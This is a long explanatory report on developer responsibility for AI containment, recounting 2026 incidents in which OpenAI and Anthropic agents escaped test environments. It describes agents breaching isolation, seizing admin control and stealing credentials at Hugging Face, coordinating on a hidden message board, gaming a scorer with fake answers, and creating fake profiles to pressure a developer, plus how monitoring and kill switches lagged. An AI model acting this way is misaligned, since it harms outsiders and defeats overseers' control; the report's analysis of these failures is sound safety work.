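# Developer responsibility for deploying AI systems before containment is secure

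## What is AI containment, and when does a system count as deployed?

AI containment is the set of measures that limit what an AI system can reach or affect, together with the means to notice a breach and stop the system. It became a practical problem once AI models could act on computer networks as well as write text. In July 2026, models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Claude models, made by the rival developer Anthropic, also broke into three companies during tests (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Such systems raise the questions of whether a developer may run a system it has not shown it can contain, and who is responsible if an outsider is harmed.

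A third party is a person or organisation harmed by an AI system that it did not build, buy or agree to use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared Hugging Face to people on the ground who are hit by a new aeroplane during a test flight, in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

### The parts of containment

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a command line, to fix a bug in a shop's billing software. The agent works on a copy of the code in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no connection to other systems. Four kinds of measures keep the agent's mistakes from affecting other people.

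Isolation determines which machines the agent's actions can affect. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses. The shop's live billing system runs elsewhere, so a command that wipes the disk wipes only the copy. Isolation is rarely total, though. An agent that repairs software may need to install other software first, and OpenAI allowed this in its sandboxes through a service the company ran. A sandbox is also just software, as the columnist Parmy Olson pointed out in *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face shows AI is getting too hard*. Like other software, it can contain bugs that a capable model may find.

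Permissions govern what the agent may do with the things it can reach. It might be allowed to edit files in the billing project and run the tests, but have no password for the customer database and need a person's approval to publish its fix. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the July breach, the company cut back standing privileges in its research systems and rearranged its networks so that the failure of one component would not by itself open a way to the internet.

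Developers use monitoring to detect when something has gone wrong. In OpenAI's August 2026 system, detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any reasoning it has written out. The company estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

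Strong AI systems run across many computers, so no one can halt them by unplugging a single machine, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Deciding to give the order takes longer. Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false before they are expected to pause the activity, so an agent could continue for an hour after the concern is detected without anyone breaking the rules.

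The response before the Hugging Face breach was even slower. An OpenAI team noticed disallowed internet access and message-passing between agents in late May, yet the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how much the messages mattered. The company has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run.

### Alignment and theft

Alignment means making a system behave as its developers intend. If the billing agent cannot fix the bug without a file it has no right to open, a well-aligned agent stops and reports the problem. Containment blocks access to the file whether or not the agent is aligned. Aligned models still need limits, because an obedient model can help a malicious user do harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this point when it separates the risk of misuse from the risk of misalignment.

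Usage of the term "containment" varies. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises, list alignment training, containment and monitoring as separate pillars, so "containment" there means something close to isolation alone. The wider sense, which also covers monitoring, fits questions of responsibility better, because a developer that isolates a system but never checks whether it has escaped has done little to contain it.

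Containment, which keeps a system's effects from getting out, is also separate from weight security, which protects the model against theft. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Halting the model doesn't prevent theft, because the weights are still worth stealing when nobody is running them. A model that copied its own weights to an outside computer would have defeated both containment and weight security.

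### From training to release

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's life into six stages, from collecting data to updates after release. Four periods matter for determining who could get hurt.

**Training** starts with pre-training, in which the model learns from huge collections of text and other data. The model takes no actions in this phase, so the danger to outsiders comes almost entirely from theft of the model. In a later phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Many of these tasks involve running code, so an agent in training can already harm anyone whose computers it reaches. This is also when developers know least about how the model will behave. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) therefore relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during this period. Since the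 July breach, the company has concluded that it should train frontier models, those at or near the highest capability, without live internet access.

**Capability testing** measures a model's most dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. Developers and outside evaluators often run these tests with safeguards reduced. A released model normally refuses to write an attack, and separate filters, known as classifiers, block much of what gets past the refusals, so testing it in that state mostly measures the safeguards. Attackers find ways around safeguards, so developers need to know what the model could do for an attacker who succeeded. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that a test without safeguards estimates the harm that an adversary with unrestricted access could do. Developers can also use the result to determine which safeguards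 the model will need on release.

This reasoning covers refusals and filters. It applies much less well to monitoring, since a monitor that only alerts a person does not affect the score. Yet OpenAI's monitors did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI estimated in hindsight that its newer system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got in. Gioino reports that Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring that covers their public versions.

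The case for isolation is less clear-cut, because it makes some tests less realistic. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a July test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute left internet access on so that agents could fetch tools as a human attacker would. Some agents then used real outside accounts and services that the institute had not authorised. Such a test puts outsiders at risk if they have something the agent can use, or if the agent mistakes their systems for its target.

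**Internal deployment** is a developer's own use of a model for real work, before or without public release. OpenAI's staff can let a model onto the wider internet, into their workplace chat and through the company's code and internal systems, by IT之家's account. Harm can then reach colleagues, customers who depend on that code, and strangers. One case from July 2026 was minor in itself. OpenAI paused internal deployment of a model that had, among other things, posted on the public code-sharing site GitHub although its instructions limited it to Slack, a chat service, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*

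Outsiders have trouble finding out which safeguards are on at this stage. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued, while acknowledging that they were speculating, that any of the usual safeguards could in theory be missing. Safeguards often make a model less capable, and companies have less commercial incentive to add them when no customer will see the result. In September 2026 Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the labs had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, but the confirmations from OpenAI and Anthropic concern test runs. There is less evidence about everyday staff use, and some of it suggests that safeguards are in place. OpenAI says that even before July it monitored a significant majority of its internal coding agents' work, and that it now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

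Researchers also disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Stix and colleagues count a system as internally deployed when only the developing organisation can use it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does privileged tasks inside a lab, such as generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. Under the narrower definition, a model stops counting as internally deployed once it is released, even if it still writes the code that trains its successor.

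**Release** exposes the most people to the model, both users and anyone they use it against. A released model also usually has the most safeguards: trained refusals, classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions. These can make a large difference. When OpenAI reran the kind of hacking test behind the July breach with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software in place, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions.

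### What counts as deploying

Many writers still use "deployment" to mean release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats deployment decisions as decisions to release a model, application or service, though it notes that companies often use their newest systems internally first. Bengio and colleagues count both internal and external use as deployment. The definition matters because it affects which systems are covered by rules and company policies on deployment. For example, if deployment means release, OpenAI never deployed the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

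METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, made the best-known case for starting earlier in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). METR argues that testing before sale works well for products such as cars, toys and medical devices because their main danger is to the consumer, so they can do little harm before they are sold. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, and a test just before release comes too late to prevent that. Thieves can steal the model, employees can misuse it, and an agent can pursue goals that nobody gave it, possibly as early as training.

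METR pointed to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society demands strong precautions long before deployment. It asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to avoid developing models that their safeguards could not handle. It still considered testing before release necessary.

METR kept the word "deployment" for release and moved the precautions earlier. Widening the word to cover earlier stages has much the same effect, and it matches the position of the third party, for whom what matters is whether the model is running and what it can reach, regardless of any launch date. By that measure, capability tests, internal use, and any training in which the model can act all count as deployment.

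The events of 2026 support METR's main point, since the harm came from models that no customer could use. But METR's list of dangers did not include capability tests, and its remedy included earlier testing. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, so testing earlier helps only if the developer contains the tests as well. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* proposes that governments require safety guarantees before development begins. Stix and colleagues read more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that "deploy" could usually be read more broadly than public release.

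### Three senses of responsibility

To say that a developer is "responsible" for a system can mean three things, and it is easy to slide between them.

Responsibility can mean a duty to take care beforehand. Suppose the developer of the billing agent switches off the monitor to save money, and the agent fixes the bug and does nothing else. Nobody has a complaint, but the developer was still careless and was lucky that nothing went wrong.

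Developer responsibility can mean blame after harm. Suppose an AI agent escapes its sandbox and deletes the appointment records of a dental clinic that has never heard of it. Blaming the developer means judging its conduct by what its staff knew or should have known, and what they could have done about it.

Responsibility can also mean a legal duty to pay for the clinic's loss, which a developer may have even if it isn't to blame. Under negligence law, a developer must pay if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, it must pay for harm it caused, however careful it was. If a developer took every reasonable precaution but a flaw nobody knew about led to the harm, it would deserve little blame and owe nothing in negligence, but it would still have to pay under strict liability.

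The sharpest disagreement is over what a developer's duty of care requires. On the containment-first view, a developer must show secure containment at one level of capability before moving to the next. Olson applied this view to OpenAI in July 2026, writing that the company probably should not build systems with advanced hacking abilities if it cannot contain them properly. On the parallel view, a developer may build and improve containment while capabilities advance. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it expects models to do most security work soon, which would let its safeguards improve along with the capabilities they must contain.

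## What harm have escaped AI systems done to outsiders?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into, or took over parts of, computer systems belonging to at least six outside organisations. They took data and passwords and left some victims with days of repair work, though the published accounts mention no physical injury. The most serious case was the breach of Hugging Face in July. OpenAI has published enough about it to show what its staff knew at each point and what they decided.

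### The warnings inside OpenAI

The behaviour began in training, two months before the breach. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 8 May OpenAI mistakenly gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required online files it could not reach. The agent tried to break out to fetch the files and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents for a file it needed. More agents found such notes and began leaving their own, which gave agents that were supposed to work separately a way to communicate.

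By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet and misused the accounts of real Hugging Face users to create material on the site. This was about six weeks before the July attack, but OpenAI found no connection between the two.

An OpenAI team saw part of this in late May, but the agents continued. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. The responders traced the activity to agents taking a hacking test and saw them passing messages through the shared service. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service.

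After the crash, OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. Staff discovered agents had gained administrator powers over the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' logins, fixed the known flaws and rebuilt it. On 7 July they restarted the hacking tests. Within about a day the agents had used previously unknown flaws to get back on the internet.

The restart is the hardest of these decisions to defend. Staff had closed the route the agents used without working out why the agents kept looking for routes. OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board, although its responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI could not have patched a flaw it did not yet know about, but a developer that has just seen agents get past its isolation in one unexpected way has good reason to expect another.

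In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a blog post the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which amounts to admitting a mistake in a way that the report's wording does not.

### The break-in and who noticed it

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a security flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Agents in several test runs inferred that Hugging Face might store material related to the test. According to a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions the intruders took between 9 and 13 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that most of these actions failed.

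In the attempts that succeeded, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they read was five datasets that appeared to relate to the hacking tests. Agents also copied some private data into public areas of the site.

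Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and it checked that its published software was clean. Other organisations download and run what Hugging Face hosts, so a corrupted model or software package could have harmed them too. The agents altered one private code repository on 13 July and proposed a change to it, but the change never reached released software.

The agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. They did not breach Modal's own platform. OpenAI (2026) also reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. They only read from two of the accounts, and used the other two to relay traffic or store data.

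Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company's AI-assisted alarm system had caught it earlier that week. Hugging Face had removed the intruder and told law enforcement, but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

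OpenAI's alarm on 19 July concerned an attack on its own internal systems. The agents had turned back to those systems after 13 July and eventually gained administrator control of a research cluster. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those passwords after a break-in to its systems. The two companies had been investigating the same attack. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

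OpenAI wrote in that first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is accurate for the alarm of 19 July but misleading about who caught the break-in. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, later told a conference that staff had not realised the models had escaped again until Hugging Face disclosed the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* likewise reported that OpenAI noticed well after Hugging Face had contained the threat. OpenAI might have taken even longer if the agents had left its own systems alone, though Hugging Face had found an OpenAI server's address in its evidence and might have traced the attack on its own.

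Hugging Face paid for the early response. Its staff worked around the clock, rebuilt servers, replaced passwords and brought in forensic specialists, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack with reduced safeguards, but when Hugging Face staff gave the attack records to commercial AI models for analysis, the models' full safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

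Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the attack's details and provide $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

### Could OpenAI have prevented it?

OpenAI was already monitoring many major training runs, but not these tests. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee says that models are tested on a separate system that the company does not monitor by default.

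OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring would have given more than a day's warning. That is probably generous, because engineers had already tuned the monitoring using what they knew about the attack. An alarm also helps only if staff act on it, and in June they received one and let the test continue. Still, the finding counts against OpenAI, because the company used a relevant precaution elsewhere but left it off for a test that asked highly capable models to hack.

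The test made trouble more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym had said that some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to measure their maximum ability. Agents that spent more effort were more likely to join the board.

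OpenAI called the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents, but all three had already appeared in May, when an agent with an impossible task tried to break out and another started leaving notes. It is less clear how much of this staff understood at the time, because OpenAI pieced together much of the pattern from old records after the breach.

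METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, independently examined the agents' records and found that 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 of those took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, contrary to the common account that they broke in to steal the answers. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce an answer for any task without solving it, and they spent most of their later effort making those answers look legitimate to the scorer. OpenAI found that its own version of the scorer never checked how an agent had got its answer, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

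A few agents read the board and declined to take part, and one wrote that breaking into Hugging Face was "clearly unethical". Another recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused, but went ahead when a different agent posted "GO".

These records are consistent with OpenAI's tests, which measured a drop of more than 100-fold in some conditions when OpenAI added its products' instructions and software. Instructions that encourage a model to stay within bounds may explain part of the difference. A developer could plausibly keep such instructions in a hacking test, since they leave the agent free to attack its assigned target.

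But the figure is a best case from preliminary experiments, and even then some danger could have remained. If the number of agents joining the attack had fallen in proportion, about seven of the 700 would still have joined, and on a shared message board one agent's discovery can be enough to bring in others.

The independent review did not cover the events that matter most to the question of fault. The reviewers worked at OpenAI for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. They could check what the agents did during the break-in. The public relies on OpenAI's own account of what staff saw in May, why they let the test continue in June and how they handled the incident of 5 July, although the security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings. Forlini noted that OpenAI also left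 out the prompt it gave the agents. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how clearly OpenAI had told the agents what was off limits.

### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began a review that eventually covered 141,006 test runs. Within two days it had found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the details.

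In the most damaging case, a test used a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional target, it attacked the real company instead. Over four runs it took passwords and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords from that computer to get further into the company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's online application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

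Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions and might never have learned of them without its review.

Anthropic argues that these cases were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment, had left an internet connection open, so Anthropic's models did not break through any isolation. They had been told in the prompt that they had no internet access, and they mostly treated what they found as part of the exercise.

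That explanation fits the first case less well, because Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real and kept going. It also doesn't clearly reduce Anthropic's share of the fault. Someone checking the test environment could have found an open internet connection, whereas OpenAI's agents used flaws that nobody knew about. Anthropic accepts that checking internet access beforehand and watching the tests as they ran would have helped, and said it was approaching the fixes as though it were solely responsible.

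Meta disclosed a similar case, in which one of its models was supposed to hack a fictitious company but broke into a real one with a website of the same name. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Meta said that Irregular had wrongly allowed internet access in this case too.

### Later disclosures

In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake online profiles to press the developer in charge to approve it. The developer did not approve the code. The institute disclosed the episode in early August and says that no harm resulted, though this depended on the judgement of a developer who was a stranger to it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and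 unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

Governments have also been affected. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Such a delay matters even when little damage follows, because an organisation that doesn't know about a break-in cannot check what was taken or fix the weakness that let the intruder in.

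OpenAI agents also took over a German wiki site earlier in the year. They used it to share tactics for getting around restrictions and set up backup pages when moderators began deleting their material, according to the technology news site The Next Web. OpenAI confirmed the episode in September, only after Reuters had reported it. Employees said they had known about it for weeks (Nolan, 2026). This is the clearest case of a developer knowing about an incident and not making it public.

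By September, OpenAI was noticing escapes much faster. On 20 September, an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alarm went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alarm.

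The known effect on outsiders was slight, and OpenAI published a report within a week. But two and a half hours is a long time for an agent that can act much faster than a person. In July, agents that could at first run code on only one part of Hugging Face's systems had gained administrator control across several clusters in under 13 hours.

### How common are escapes?

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The number cannot be turned into a rate because it comes without a count of the agents OpenAI ran. The publication of a case also does not mean that it harmed an outsider.

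In Anthropic's review, six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The review covered only hacking tests, in which the models had instructions to attack something, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary office use. It also counts only the break-ins that reviewers found. If the rate held, a developer that ran a million such tests would expect about 40 break-ins, so even rare failures could affect many outsiders as testing grows.

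The public record is probably incomplete. Booth reported that no law required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face breach. Several cases became public only after something outside the developer prompted a disclosure or a search. Hugging Face went public before OpenAI knew of its own part, OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic's review, and Reuters revealed the German wiki case. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. One earlier escape at Anthropic was discovered when the model emailed a researcher who was eating lunch in a park.

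Missing cases would make escapes look rarer than they are, and could also make the typical escape look more harmful than it is, because a large break-in is harder to overlook or conceal than an agent that briefly reaches a website.

The limited damage is also weak evidence that future escapes will be mild. At Hugging Face, the agents were looking for material about a test and had little use for anything else. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. OpenAI's containment did not force them to do this. Agents with the same access and a different aim could have done far more damage in the days before OpenAI noticed.

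## Why might developers owe proof of containment before they scale up?

Nobody at Hugging Face agreed to take part in OpenAI's hacking test. That lack of consent is one reason to think developers should show they can contain their current systems before they build more capable ones. Other reasons concern who should have to supply the evidence and what to do about irreparable damage.

### Risk without consent

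David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, declined to praise OpenAI for admitting the breach and said he would celebrate "when they stop putting my life at risk", according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, made a similar complaint in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writing that AI companies are on track to "impose an unprecedented level of risk on society".

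One argument is that people have a moral claim against anyone who exposes them to danger, unless there is a good reason for it, such as their agreement or a fair share of the benefits. Developers whose agents can break out of a test expose outsiders who have neither agreed to the danger nor received a fair share of the benefits. On this view, developers should remove the danger, or show that it is small, before they add to it by scaling up.

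The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a risk can be and still violate someone's rights. If every increase in risk does, nobody may drive a car through a town where other people live. Most philosophers treat driving as a clear case of permissible risk, as *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* notes, so they distrust any theory that forbids it. Critics of the containment-first view can therefore object that if motorists may endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, OpenAI may likewise endanger Hugging Face.

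One solution is to set a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights. Another is to permit the risk but require compensation. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that a right against risk seems doomed unless someone can specify the threshold. Nozick doubted that anyone could, since stealing even a penny violates a person's rights.

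The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson bases his answer on fair exchange, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on risk. He holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions, but that this right is overridden when the risk is part of a fair system that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, neighbors may drive near each other's houses because they all have the same permission. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which is also influential, whether an action is acceptable depends on whether anyone affected could reasonably reject the principle behind it. A pedestrian could certainly reject a principle that allows drunk driving, but hardly one that allows only careful driving.

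Hugging Face doesn't run agents that might break into OpenAI, so the risk between them is one-sided. Outsiders do get some benefit from AI. Hugging Face makes its money from the AI industry, and the dental clinic whose records an agent deletes may use AI for its billing. But the general benefits of AI cannot excuse every risk a developer takes. Roads benefit nearly everyone, and a driver still has no excuse for worn-out brakes. Hugging Face had no share in whatever OpenAI saved by leaving its hacking tests unmonitored.

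So the consent argument is strong against risks that a developer could easily remove. It is a weaker case for holding back a whole generation of models, because outsiders would also have to wait for the benefits. But driving gives developers only limited support as a precedent, because most countries make drivers pass a test and buy insurance before they use the road.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed who was vulnerable to AI risks and who was responsible for them. They judged nearly every sector vulnerable, but for most risks they assigned primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as regulators. Other dangerous industries use compulsory standards, enforcement and liability to hold those responsible for risks accountable to those who are vulnerable. The study describes such mechanisms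 for AI as "nascent or absent", which makes it hard to call the present exchange of risks fair.

### Who should have to prove what

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed a proposal to slow frontier development. He also said that if AI experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Under that approach, a lab carries on until someone shows that it is unsafe, whereas the containment-first view requires the lab to show that it is safe before scaling up.

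The choice of default matters most when nobody knows whether containment will hold. Someone then has to bear the burden of that uncertainty, and the developer is the natural candidate because it created the hazard and has the best access to the facts. Judge Christopher Weeramantry reasoned this way about nuclear testing in a dissent at the International Court of Justice, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends his reasoning to AI developers. A dissent doesn't make law, however. The paper also describes a weaker reading of precaution, under which uncertainty allows governments to restrict an activity but doesn't require them to.

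Hugging Face noticed the July break-in first, which complicates the claim that the developer knows most. But only OpenAI had seen the earlier warnings, and only OpenAI could have tested its sandboxes before the breach.

Critics can object that requiring proof of containment reverses the ordinary rule of evidence in science, where people who assert that something exists have to prove it. If a developer must disprove every imagined escape, anyone who raises a worry can stop its research.

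Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, replies that the scientific rule keeps researchers from following false leads but is a poor guide to decisions about danger. Hansson imagines checking a revolver, finding it empty and saying that he knows it is unloaded. If someone then pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he could reasonably refuse. The evidence would be the same, but a mistake could now kill him. By the same reasoning, OpenAI needed better evidence to restart its hacking tests in July than to restore the crashed service.

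The critics still have a point that an idle worry shouldn't be enough to demand proof of containment. Hansson accepts that weak evidence needs scientific judgement before anyone acts on it, and the precautionary principle in international law applies only where a suspicion is scientifically reasonable. After the break-ins of 2026, suspicion about agents in hacking tests easily meets that standard, while suspicion about a weather-forecasting model doesn't. The burden of proof should therefore grow with what a system can do.

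Developers have already accepted part of this burden of proof. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of knowledge about weapons. OpenAI likewise added safeguards to two systems without "definitive evidence" that they needed them. Those decisions concerned misuse of released models, and the releases went ahead. Proponents of the containment-first view want developers to show similar caution about escapes before they build the next model.

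*Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) proposes that developers of the most powerful systems build a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, at the design stage. A developer has no new model to test at that stage, but it can test its sandboxes, monitors and means of stopping a run against the model it already has.

The developer also has the most to gain from a favourable answer. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has called for developers to demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, September 2026).

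### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

A landowner who leaves an old forest standing this year can still cut it down next year, knowing more about what it is worth, but cutting it down now makes that later knowledge useless for the decision. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that when one choice is permanent and better information is on the way, the permanent choice must bring enough benefit to make up for the lost chance to decide later. This holds even for an owner who has no special dislike of risk.

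A developer is in the owner's position if its model could escape and do permanent harm. It can wait and still launch later, but it may be unable to reverse a launch. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Who Can Say No?* that people control an irreversible decision only if they can stop it before its effects become permanent.

Waiting can also do permanent harm. If a more capable model would have helped find a drug six months sooner, some patients will die in those months. Irreversibility therefore doesn't settle whether to wait, and someone has to compare the losses on each side. Waiting has the advantage that it postpones most benefits without destroying them.

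The harm in 2026 was mostly repairable, so the argument from irreversibility depends on worse escapes that have not yet happened. Tom's Hardware quotes David Robinson, who left OpenAI in autumn 2026 after leading work on its safety reports, as saying that an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any single nuclear meltdown.

### When is a six-month delay worth it?

To illustrate the comparison with invented figures, suppose a developer plans to run a new model for two years. With current security, the model has a 10% chance each year of escaping and harming outsiders. Six months of security work would cut that yearly chance to 4%. The delay would cost $300 million, including both the developer's lost income and the lost benefits to users.

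The expected number of escapes over the two years is 0.20 if the developer launches now (2 × 10%) and 0.08 if it waits (2 × 4%), so the delay prevents 0.12 escapes on average. Waiting is worth it if the loss from an escape would be more than $2.5 billion ($300 million ÷ 0.12).

| Loss to outsiders from one escape | Expected loss that the delay prevents | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1.2 million | Launch now |
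| $1 billion | $120 million | Launch now |
| $2.5 billion | $300 million | Equal |
| $20 billion | $2.4 billion | Wait |

The size of the potential loss usually determines whether the delay is worth its cost. The break-even loss is $2.5 billion, which would rise to $5 billion if the delay cost twice as much and fall to $1.5 billion if the security work removed the risk entirely. Plausible losses vary far more: a break-in that staff can clean up might cost a few million dollars, and a damaged power grid many billions.

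The exception is a delay that improves security only slightly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, a newsletter from August 2026, predicted that robust containment would probably take years and that escapes might become more frequent unless developers deliberately slowed down. If six months of work cut the yearly risk only from 10% to 9%, the loss would have to exceed $15 billion to justify the wait. The delay could also protect outsiders less if a rival carried on.

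Arrow and Fisher's point is that the developer can use what it learns during the six months to decide whether to launch at all, whereas the example so far assumes that it will launch regardless. Suppose an escape would cost outsiders $2 billion. The delay then prevents an expected loss of $240 million, which is $60 million less than the delay costs. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that the tests reveal a flaw that nobody can fix and that would make one escape certain. (The 4% yearly risk already includes this possibility.) The developer would then cancel the model, giving up benefits of, say, $500 million to spare outsiders a $2 billion loss. A 5% chance of that $1.5 billion gain is worth $75 million, which raises the value of waiting to $315 million, more than the delay costs.

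A developer that launched at once would discover the same flaw, but only through the escape itself.

The sums count a dollar lost by an outsider the same as a dollar lost by the developer. A developer that counted only its own money would launch in every row of the table, unless someone made it pay for the damage. The sums also give no extra weight to disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry compares a 1-in-1,000 chance of one death with a 1-in-100,000 chance of fifty deaths. The second has fewer expected deaths, but a reasonable person might still choose the first to avoid the larger disaster. Anyone who would make the same choice about AI has a reason to wait longer than the table suggests.

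### Laboratories and nuclear plants

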